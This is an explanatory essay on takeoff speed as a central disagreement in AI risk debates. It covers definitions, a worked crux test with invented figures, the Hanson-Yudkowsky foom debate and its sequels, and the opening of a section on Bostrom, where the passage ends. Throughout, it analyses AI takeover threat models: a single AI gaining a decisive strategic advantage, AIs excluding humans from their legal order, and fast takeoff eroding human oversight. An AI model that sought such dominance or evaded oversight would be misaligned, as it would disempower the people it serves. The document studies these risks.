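# Takeoff speed as the central disagreement in AI risk debates

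## What takeoff speed means and how to test whether it is a crux

Artificial intelligence (AI) *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to vastly greater ability or impact. It is usually defined as starting with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a human, and ending with superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI gets from one to the other. Forecasts range from hours to decades, and some people expect no takeoff at all.

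Since 2008, several prominent debates about whether advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity have narrowed to the question of takeoff speed. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks this question has been central to the disagreement all along. In her view, how quickly AI and the technology it invents pull away from what exists today largely determines whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, whether AI systems with the wrong goals could wipe people out, and whether governments should slow AI development.

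Takeoff speed is separate from *timelines*, which concern when AGI (or some similar milestone) arrives. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed things down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers. Someone could accept that forecast and still expect the transformation that follows to take decades. Date and speed may be correlated, though writers disagree about how. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a longer wait for the first milestone. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues nearly the reverse, that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, because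 only a handful of companies work at the frontier now and they could coordinate more easily.

### Why people care how long it takes

Most people who fear AI expect something to go wrong with early systems, and they want to know whether anyone could fix it in time. Somebody has to notice the failure, researchers have to find the cause and a remedy, and then companies and governments have to adopt the remedy or agree to hold back until they have one. A study can take months, and a treaty usually takes years. If takeoff lasts ten years, people can repeat this process several times and learn something about the next generation of systems each time. If it lasts a week, they have to rely on what they worked out beforehand.

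*Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, since humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). Present calls for delay rest on similar reasoning. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) wants AI developers to slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake later.

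*Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI so that each gain speeds the next, could make a takeoff short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that AI systems that can do research add to the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. But ideas get harder to find as a field uses up its easy ones. The balance between these two effects is measured by *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the gains in workforce and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

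Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If such values held after AI had fully automated AI research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation rests on limited data, and Chan and colleagues describe the overall evidence as preliminary and mixed. Shortages of computing power for experiments could slow this acceleration, as could training runs that now last three months or more.

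They also explain why acceleration would be harmful even if people worked as hard as they could throughout. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time. (In cyber security, where attack and defence are both mostly digital, they think defenders might keep pace.) As humans do less of the research, they also lose opportunities to spot problems in it and the expertise to do so. A fast takeoff could therefore weaken oversight as well as shorten the time for it. Chan and colleagues concede that AI could also speed up safety research, and that it could become superhuman in a few fields long before the rest, which would give society more warning.

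### Four things that people call speed

Someone who calls a takeoff fast may mean that it is short, that it breaks with the earlier trend, that one project pulls far ahead of the others, or that AI has little visible effect on the world until late. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists more than ten definitions. Its author wrote it after asking people what they meant by "slow" and "fast" and getting unexpected answers.

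The simplest measure of takeoff speed is calendar duration, but that depends on which events mark the start and end. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could readily automate all of them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists some of the endpoints people use: an AI system with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, or a visible takeover by AI. Two people who expect exactly the same events could therefore report takeoffs of six months and six years. Cotra suspects that people with the very shortest timelines tend to have a milder version of AGI in mind, which starts their clock sooner and makes their takeoff look longer.

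A *discontinuity* is a jump well above the earlier trend. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes a definition by the researcher Katja Grace, which measures the size of a jump in years of past progress. If a score has risen by 10 points a year and one new system raises it by 50, that is a discontinuity of five years. Progress can be very fast without a discontinuity. If a quantity has doubled every month for a year, another doubling next month continues the trend, and the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe could proceed like that. The definition's weakness is that the result depends on which trend someone chooses. Someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated the nineteenth and might call the Industrial Revolution a discontinuity, while someone who looked at ten thousand years of accelerating growth might not.

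Takeoffs also differ in how concentrated they are. In a *local takeoff* one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, whereas in a *global takeoff* many projects advance together. The worry is that a local takeoff could give one company, state or AI system a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Duration matters because the same lead in calendar time is a larger technological lead when progress is faster. If two projects are six months apart and technology advances at ten times its old pace, the leader is ahead by five years of progress at the old pace. At four hundred times the old pace, the leader is ahead by two centuries of such progress. But a fast takeoff need not be local, since rivals who buy the same chips and copy the same methods could all accelerate together.

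Finally, takeoff speed may refer to whether AI has large economic effects before the end of the takeoff. Christiano, for example, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Cotra prefers to look at physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. In her account of the fast view, AI research automates itself and yields vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly improves. Then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs physical automation as well as software, so people see its effects earlier, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

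The same takeoff can be continuous by one measure and abrupt by another. In a footnote on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that in her fast scenario a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would climb rapidly but smoothly. A graph of physical technology, which is closer to what people outside the AI companies would experience, would stay nearly flat and then shoot up. So an engineer inside a company and a minister outside it could both be right while disagreeing about whether there had been a jump.

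In common usage, "fast" and "slow" each combine several of these senses. A *fast takeoff* (also *hard takeoff* or *foom*) lasts hours to months, usually with little large-scale impact beforehand. In a *slow takeoff*, which is still fast by historical standards, AI transforms the economy for years before it becomes overwhelming. A *gradualist* expects a continuous takeoff in which weaker systems have large effects first. Bostrom reserves "slow" for takeoffs of decades or centuries, so a five-year takeoff is moderate on his scale but can be slow in common usage.

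### What a crux is

A *crux* is a belief that, if changed, would change one's conclusion on the wider question. The practice of looking for cruxes owes much to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches a technique called *double crux*. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about and that would change either one's mind about the first. In the example Duncan Sabien wrote for CFAR, one person favours school uniforms and the other does not, and they discover that they also disagree about whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. If each would switch sides on uniforms after losing the argument about clothes, they have a double crux. Finding it is progress even before they settle it, because they now agree about what the answer depends on.

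A belief can also be a crux for only one side. If the opponent of uniforms objects mainly to the cost, evidence about rich and poor pupils might change the supporter's mind but not the opponent's. CFAR allows for such cases and says that a pair can usefully focus on one person's cruxes if the other's are unclear. Some beliefs have no single crux. For example, a person might have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough to support it.

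Two more pieces of CFAR's advice matter for takeoff speed. CFAR advises people to define their terms first, since some disagreements disappear at that stage. It also advises them to look for their own cruxes before hearing the other person's, to avoid anchoring on them. Sabien's *Double Crux*, the version of the method in CFAR's handbook, mentions a separate class, which came before double crux, on finding the cruxes in one's own beliefs.

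### The crux test

CFAR's description of a crux is close to all-or-nothing: the claim falls and the conclusion falls with it. Its method does cover people who differ only in confidence, say 60% against 90%, and disagreements about AI are mostly of that kind. So it helps to have a version with degrees. The *crux test* gives one side the other's estimate of takeoff speed, leaves everything else alone, and looks at how far its estimate of catastrophe moves. Take catastrophe to mean that AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it, and treat every takeoff as either fast or slow. Then:

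P(catastrophe) = P(fast) × P(catastrophe | fast) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow)

P(fast) is the probability of a fast takeoff, P(slow) is 1 minus P(fast), and P(catastrophe | fast) is the probability of catastrophe if takeoff is fast. The people and numbers in this table are invented.

| | P(fast) | P(catastrophe \| fast) | P(catastrophe \| slow) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.945 |
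| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| B with A's view of speed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| A with B's view of speed | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.915 |

A and B start 0.725 apart. If B adopts A's view of speed, B's estimate more than doubles, from 0.22 to 0.46. If A adopts B's view, A's estimate falls by only 0.03. Speed is therefore a crux for B but hardly one for A. The shifts differ because each equals the change in P(fast) multiplied by the difference between that person's two conditional probabilities. That difference is 0.4 for B, who thinks time helps a great deal, and 0.05 for A, who thinks humanity probably fails however long it has.

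Most of the gap lies in the conditional terms. If B kept the 0.3 for a fast takeoff but adopted A's two conditional probabilities, B's estimate would be 0.915, close to A's. Agreeing about speed would still leave them far apart, at 0.95 and 0.5 if both became certain of a fast takeoff and at 0.9 and 0.1 if both became certain of a slow one. A and B disagree mainly about whether people could use the extra time, and less about the shape of the growth curve.

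Another invented pair agree that the probability of catastrophe is 0.9 after a fast takeoff and 0.1 after a slow one, but one of them gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are therefore 0.82 and 0.18. Speed is the root of their dispute, because agreeing about it would remove the whole difference.

Real people do sometimes hold views on which speed matters little. The argument in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* is that steady progress at the present rate will make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years anyway, so it isn't obvious that an explosion would be more dangerous. In the terms of the test, this puts the two conditional probabilities close together. Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, debates Prakash Narayanan, who expects recursive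 self-improvement within a year and still gives doom by 2050 a probability of zero, because he thinks that competition will keep any one AI from running away with the future. (He also doubts that self-improvement is very powerful, so he is not a clean case.)

The test works only if both sides mean the same thing by "fast". If A means a discontinuity and B means a short calendar time, swapping their numbers doesn't swap their beliefs. The test also holds the conditional probabilities fixed, though these may change too. Suppose A gives up on a fast takeoff after concluding that AI's abilities build up in small steps. A might then also expect researchers to learn from the failures of weaker systems, which would lower A's 0.9 probability of catastrophe given a slow takeoff. In that case the test understates how much the argument about speed matters. Finally, the test measures only estimates of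 catastrophe, but speed can also matter to decisions. Someone as pessimistic as A might still choose different research depending on whether they expect years of warning.

### Root or inheritance

Debates about AI risk may keep arriving at takeoff speed because speed is the root of the disagreement, which is Cotra's position. If she is right, giving either side the other's view of speed should usually close most of the gap between them. Her claim is somewhat easier to defend than it first appears, because she counts expecting no takeoff at all as a view about speed. Speed in her sense therefore includes how powerful AI eventually becomes, and few people doubt that this matters to the risk.

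The alternative is that the debaters inherited the question. In that case, someone framed the dispute in terms of speed early on, later participants picked up the vocabulary from reading earlier ones, and people kept arguing about speed whether or not it affected their conclusions. Signs of this would be borrowed terms, explicit replies to earlier debaters, and crux tests in which one side's conclusion barely changes.

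Both hypotheses can be true, since people may inherit a good question. But inheritance makes the repetition weaker evidence. Six pairs of debaters who trace their disagreement to takeoff speed provide six separate reasons to think it is fundamental if each pair did so independently, but only one if five of the pairs took the idea from the first.

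## Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

The first of these debates took place on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote together. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on what he called *Friendly AI*, meaning AI whose goals stay good for humanity however powerful it becomes. They exchanged a few posts in June 2008 and argued at length in November and December. MIRI later collected the posts, some of the comments and several sequels in an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

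They had disagreed about something similar on a mailing list in 1998. Hanson argued that if AI progress came from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this is far from true, he thought AI must depend on many small insights that take years to pick up. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity* with a new result from biology suggesting that evolution doesn't work only through tiny mutations.

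### Hanson's case

Hanson started from the history of economic growth. He argued that growth rates hold steady for very long periods and then jump, with little warning, to a faster one. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. By his estimates, the number of human foragers doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. If the pattern continued, the next jump would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. He treated this as suggestive, and put the chance that the pattern would not roughly continue at between a quarter and a half.

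Hanson guessed that the next jump would come from *whole-brain emulation*, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Emulated people, or *ems*, could copy themselves, so the workforce could grow about as fast as factories could build computers. He later repeated the forecast on the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show*, estimating that an em economy would double roughly every month.

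Hanson predicted rapid change. An economy that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after a year. But he thought the whole economy would speed up together, because innovations spread.

In a post of 16 November, Hanson listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead grows if competitors start with very different resources, if early wins help with later ones, or if a few crucial design choices determine quality. It shrinks if information leaks, or if competitors share standards and buy from one another. Hanson thought leads had been shrinking over history, mainly because information had become leakier. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, whereas the gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated.

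Hanson invented a company called UberTool to examine the idea of a runaway project. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another, and it wants a venture capitalist to spend millions on improving them over many rounds. It plans to keep the main results to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

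Hanson then offered the nearest real case he knew, Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved them, since useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to take over the world if nobody should have expected it of Engelbart's team.

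Hanson made the same argument about minds by distinguishing *architecture*, a system's most important and least modular features, from *content*, its many small modular ones. If AI systems improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers mostly follow common standards that let them share it, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly, but it would be hard for one project to get far ahead. A project could do so only if a few changes of architecture were worth more than everybody else's content. For that case, Hanson roughly calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. He also saw no evidence in AI research of such a dense sequence of insights. In his view, academics kept recycling a few architectures and gave them too little content.

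### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky started from the idea of an *optimization process*, which hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. If you shuffle a car's atoms at random, you will almost never get something that drives, so a car must be the product of some kind of search. Natural selection and human thought are both optimization processes. He then separated the *object level*, the things an optimizer produces, from the *meta level*, the optimizer itself. Cats, which evolution produces, don't change how evolution works, and scientific theories barely change the design of the brain. In both cases the products accumulate while the optimizer stays nearly the same. Occasionally the optimizer does change, as evolution did with sex and human thought did with science, and progress is faster from then on.

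Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood its own source code could rewrite its entire optimizer, so each improvement would help it find the next. A weak AI would get nowhere, just as a chimpanzee would if told to redesign its brain. Above some threshold, though, he expected the improvements to continue until the AI approached the limits of its hardware. He credited the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the statistician I. J. Good.

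He also gave a simple model of researchers who run on the computers that they are improving. Take *y* to be the logarithm of computing power. With human researchers, *y* rises by the same amount each year. If the researchers speed up as their computers do, then

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

where *C* is a constant. As the time *t* approaches *C*, *y* goes to infinity. Suppose, for example, that the first doubling of computing power takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and endlessly many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky didn't claim that this would really go to infinity, only that it would hold for as long as chips would otherwise have kept improving exponentially.

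Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's model leaves too much out. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. Someone who picks two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns can easily derive an explosion. The objection is a good one because, in terms of *r*, the returns to research effort, Yudkowsky's model assumes that ideas never get harder to find.

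Yudkowsky had reasons to doubt that difficulty would rise quickly around the human level. Evolution applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors, and successive gains in intelligence don't seem to have taken exponentially longer. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a similar design, yet only humans built a technological civilization. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and human reasoning has many known flaws. Hanson agreed that evolution's stupidity suggests there are substantial improvements to find, but said this is no evidence of how quickly they can be found. He said he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

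Hanson also tried to test the theory against history. If changes to the optimizer matter most, the biggest accelerations should coincide with them. But Hanson argued that the arrival of humans, farming and industry produced jumps in growth of similar size, and that it isn't plausible that writing caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky answered that growth was the wrong measure. A new wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy could leave fewer wolves alive, although evolution has made progress. Hanson asked how Yudkowsky could be confident in abstractions that he couldn't connect to the historical record. Yudkowsky said he wanted only loose, qualitative conclusions from them, which need less support than precise ones. That seems fair for the claim that things should speed up, but a prediction that one AI will outrun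 the whole world needs more support.

Finally, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement could put a single small project ahead of the rest. He thought intelligence came mostly from architecture, meaning the ability to learn, and that architecture came mostly from deep insight. A well-designed mind would need much less data than a human, so it could learn enough from a few programmers acting as teachers and, later, from existing electronic data. Hanson expected AI projects to pool their knowledge, but Yudkowsky did not. He thought two systems with different architectures would each form their own concept of an apple, for example, and neither could use the other's. The first project to pass the threshold could therefore keep its gains and pull ahead.

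Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that an intelligence explosion would take a week or a few weeks. Yudkowsky argued that it would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century, which is a small range compared with the full range of timescales, from the shortest in physics to the age of the universe. He called this version of the argument naive, and it is weak because it treats us as knowing nothing about how long research takes. Anyone who thinks AI needs to run experiments or build factories has a reason to expect something between a week and a century.

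### How the question narrowed

At first, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about much more than speed. On 18 November, in *Setting the Stage*, Hanson wrote that they both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly about whether emulations or hand-written AI would come first. They also disagreed about how urgent a theory of Friendly AI was, whose values should shape the future, and how to reason about something that has never happened before.

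Their most persistent disagreement was about method. Hanson relied on concepts from growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. Yudkowsky thought such evidence becomes unreliable when the causes behind it change. For example, human engineers produced the steady improvement in computer chips, so he wouldn't extend that trend past the point where engineers think a million times faster. In these cases he preferred to reason about the causes directly and accept a vaguer answer. He later complained, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, that people who argue from precedent end up playing "reference class tennis". One commenter had grouped the intelligence explosion with failed prophecies of a new world and concluded that it wouldn't happen, while Hanson had grouped it with the rise of farming and industry and predicted an enormous acceleration.

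Hanson nevertheless said their largest disagreement was over whether one hand-written AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the probability below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky had been moving towards the same question, and two days earlier he had told Hanson that his post on competitors' leads should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

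Hanson and Yudkowsky had a particular reason to look for one decisive question. Both believed that two rational people should not knowingly go on disagreeing, since each should treat the other's opinion as evidence. Yudkowsky gave an example in *The Mechanics of Disagreement*. You tell someone there is an 80% chance that a fair coin landed heads, which means you have evidence of 4:1 for heads. They take that into account and reply 25%, or odds of 1:3. If they gave your evidence full weight, their own must be 1:12, and you should adopt their answer. But if they thought you were overconfident and counted your evidence as only 2:1, theirs is 1:6. If you still trust your 4:1, you get 4:6, or 40%, and the two of you still disagree. The answer then depends on which of you is the better judge of your own reliability, and there, he wrote, "the argument trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

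Hanson's way of arguing narrowed the debate further. He told Yudkowsky that at a talk he ignores doubtful remarks until the speaker reaches the main point, and then objects only to what the main point depends on. Yudkowsky preferred to settle his premises one by one, in order. Hanson kept asking for the key argument and, when he didn't get it in the form he wanted, wrote his own summary. By 7 December, in *Wrapping Up*, he had decided that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". On 10 December, in *What Core Argument?*, he reduced Yudkowsky's position to one AI that grows by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, and said that hardly any specialist would accept this. Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't his view. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it acquired nanotechnology, and further gains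 after that.

But they didn't agree that speed was the source of the dispute. The day after Hanson named locality, Yudkowsky traced the dispute to Hanson treating minds as sealed boxes, much like humans but cheaper, and never asking what would happen if someone changed the design inside. A day later Hanson proposed that they disagreed about our heritage, meaning what the past has left us and what we should pass on. People probably remember locality best partly because it was the easiest to state as a forecast and give a probability. When the economics website Econlib (2013) announced the free ebook, the writer sided with Hanson and summed up the debate as gradual, decentralized change against a sudden "foom" with a dramatic first-mover advantage. The writer was also surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible, which neither debater had disputed.

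### What agreement about speed would have settled

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave a probability of catastrophe for each kind of takeoff in 2008, so the crux test can't produce numbers here. But each said something about what he would think if the other were right about takeoff.

In the comments on *Not Taking Over the World*, Hanson said he approved of Yudkowsky's work on what to do with overwhelming power, even if the chance of anyone getting it was small. His only objection was that people who overestimated this chance would neglect other important problems. He had also written that if Yudkowsky were sure of his forecast, he should press on with his plan to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, although most people would see it as an act of war. So Hanson gave Friendly AI low priority largely because he thought a sudden, local takeoff was unlikely.

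Both men cared about whether anyone outside the project would know in time to intervene, which doesn't depend on calendar time alone. Yudkowsky said his argument would survive if the explosion took two years instead of a week. Hanson answered that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

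Yudkowsky would have changed his view much less. He told Hanson it was far easier to argue that AIs wouldn't pull ahead of one another than that AIs as a group wouldn't pull ahead of humans. If thousands of AIs advanced together and none of them cared about people, he expected them to agree easily to exclude slow, defenceless and unproductive humans from their legal system. Hanson noticed that this was why Yudkowsky feared even a global takeoff, and Yudkowsky confirmed it.

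Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a society of AIs would respect the property and lives of people who contributed nothing to it, a question that has little to do with growth curves. Hanson thought it would, because AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace with each other, and a campaign to rob or exterminate humans would threaten those institutions. He believed most economists would agree that selfish creatures can sustain such institutions at moderately greater cost. He also questioned why AIs that nobody had explicitly made friendly should be purely selfish.

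Legal systems have not reliably protected the weak, which weakens Hanson's argument. European settlers in the Americas and Australia took land from the people who lived there while enforcing property law among themselves, and the settlers' institutions survived. Rich societies today do support many retired people, and very few of the rich try to abolish retirees' pensions. But retirees vote and have children in the workforce, so it is unclear whether humans among AIs would be in a similar position.

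### The sequels, 2011 to 2024

Hanson and Yudkowsky held a live debate on locality in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions, and Hanson argued against it. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson counted the evening as a "win" with the audience but said this probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates. He still thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to dominant within a few weeks.

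The debate also raised a doubt about which small project Yudkowsky had in mind. He said that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when governments try to develop AI, though he allowed that this might change. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* asks why he seemed to think that an organisation as small as MIRI could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. However, a local takeoff requires only that some project get far ahead, and that project could be one of the largest.

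Yudkowsky made his argument more formal in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that is also the last chapter of the ebook. He identified the central question as the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. This means how much additional mental labour an AI gains by using its mental labour to develop better algorithms or faster chips, and whether that gain leads to a larger or smaller improvement the next time. He reviewed evidence from human evolution, chip manufacture and chess programs, and suggested that each side should write down its return curves and say which possibilities history had ruled out. He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, such as Hanson's em economy. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* that use data to address nearly the same question.

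The wiki page *the hanson yudkowsky ai foom debate* records later rounds in 2014 and 2017. In 2014, Hanson responded to Nick Bostrom's book of that year with the post *I Still Don't Get Foom*, restating his doubt that one small project could out-innovate the rest of the world. The 2017 round was about AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Within days it was beating an earlier version that had defeated one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple architecture had very quickly surpassed all human knowledge of Go without learning from any of it. Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that no collection of them had ever come close to general intelligence.

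AlphaGo Zero was also a favourable case for Yudkowsky because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much perfect experience as it needs. A program that learns medicine or politics can't do that. Later language models fit neither man's 2008 picture well. They learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, the inherited content that Hanson said AI would need, and several rival companies build them with similar methods and stay fairly close together. But in 2008 Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, and he admired Cyc, a project that entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Large, general learning systems have since gone much further than anything like Cyc. Yudkowsky had expected progress to come from people who understood intelligence, and he was dismissive of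 those who hoped that neural networks would work without such understanding.

Paul Christiano revived the gradualist side in 2018 on different grounds, and in 2021 Yudkowsky likened him to Hanson. In 2024 Hanson debated the podcast host Liron Shapira. Hanson put the probability of doom below 1%, and Shapira put it at about 50%. The notes to Shapira's follow-up episode, *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis*, list topics including how economic growth diffuses, how much room there is above human intelligence, what part culture plays in intelligence, and whether "optimization power" or "innovation" is the better concept for predicting progress. Most of these were already in dispute in 2008.

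A "conjunction argument" for a low probability of doom breaks the catastrophe into steps that must all happen. Seven independent steps at 50% each give a probability below 1%. By contrast, in 2008 Yudkowsky gave three reasons to expect a hard takeoff, any one of which he thought might be sufficient: computers doing the research, the steep rise from chimpanzee to human, and the possibility of suddenly giving an AI far more hardware. If each reason independently has a 50% chance of being sufficient, the probability of a hard takeoff is 87.5%. Neither calculation is worth much without an argument that the steps or reasons are independent, and they probably aren't. For example, an AI capable enough to get through one step is more likely to get through the next.

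### Successors unlike us

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much it matters if our successors don't share our values, a question that no forecast of speed could settle. In *Two Visions of Heritage*, Hanson described the past as a long accumulation of innovations in cells, minds and economies, which carry both beliefs and values. He expected this accumulation to continue, with beliefs and values still changing, as people became ems and later passed the contents of their minds into new kinds of AI. He thought limited property rights would survive because future beings would want to keep the peace, so old-fashioned humans would own a tiny fraction of an immense income and live comfortably on it. He contrasted this with a story he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which a few geniuses build a god that loves whatever they told it to love and discards everything else.

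Yudkowsky said that this misrepresented him. He wanted an AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, not to have its programmers' values imposed on it. He was more interested in Hanson's calm about changing values. If hardly anyone in the future shares your values, he argued, you should expect that future to contain very little that you value. He asked Hanson what good he expected to come about even if almost nobody wanted it for its own sake. If the answer was nothing, people should accept almost any risk to prevent such a future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wished it to be. As an example of a change that didn't seem terrible to him, he suggested ems who were only mildly upset at death because many recent copies of themselves would live on.

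In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson considered a plan to ensure that the first advanced AI has approved values and then stops every other team. He doubted the plan was feasible and was wary of the concentration of power it would require. He called it "value totalitarianism", but accepted that it belonged among the possible responses to conflict between generations.

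By 2023 Hanson was arguing that people should see AIs as family. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a critical blog post, quotes his article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, where he calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" and says that natural selection doesn't favour partiality to one's own generation over later ones. The appeal to natural selection is hard to accept, since selection favoured parents who cared for their children because the children carried their genes, and AIs carry none. Hanson also argues, without relying on biology, that human values have changed enormously and would keep changing without AI, so anyone who fears AIs for having strange values should fear distant human descendants as well. He thinks those who fear only the AIs are showing partiality to their own kind.

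In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz records a conversation in which a woman called Katja worries that AIs might just want to make profit. Hanson answers that people already want to make profit. His most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. Katja is willing to see her tastes change, but she doesn't want to lose the underlying value of having things she enjoys. By that standard, Hanson's reply addresses only part of her worry, since people who want profit usually want other things too and spend the money on them.

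This affects how to read Hanson's estimate of below 1%. Suppose he and Yudkowsky both expected a global takeoff lasting five years, after which AIs did nearly all the work and owned nearly everything, while humans lived peacefully on a small share. Hanson might describe this as one generation handing over to the next, as earlier generations have, but Yudkowsky would want to know what the AIs valued before calling it anything but a catastrophe.

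## Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014

Six years after the blog debate, Bostrom (2014) made takeoff speed a premise of his book *Superintelligence*, which argues that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Bostrom was a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In his acknowledgements he thanks Hanson and Yudkowsky, along with Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who later doubted that AI would advance in sudden jumps.

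Bostrom drew on both sides of the debate. He mentioned Hanson's growth estimates, and the further jump they suggest, but put little weight on them. From Yudkowsky he took the point that people see a huge gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, although the two are almost neighbours on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI could therefore seem stupid for a long time and then cross the whole human range in about a month.

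Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly argued about speed and locality together, but Bostrom separated the two questions. He asked how long takeoff would last, and in the next chapter he used the answer to judge whether one project would end up far ahead of the rest.

### The formula

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries, though a chapter later he allowed a fast takeoff to take weeks. In a fast takeoff, the news would barely have time to get out, so outsiders could hardly respond. In a moderate one, he imagined political turmoil, with laid-off workers protesting and small groups gaining unusual influence. He conceded that fast and moderate takeoffs have no precedent, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades, but he still thought a slow takeoff improbable.

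He based this on a simple formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

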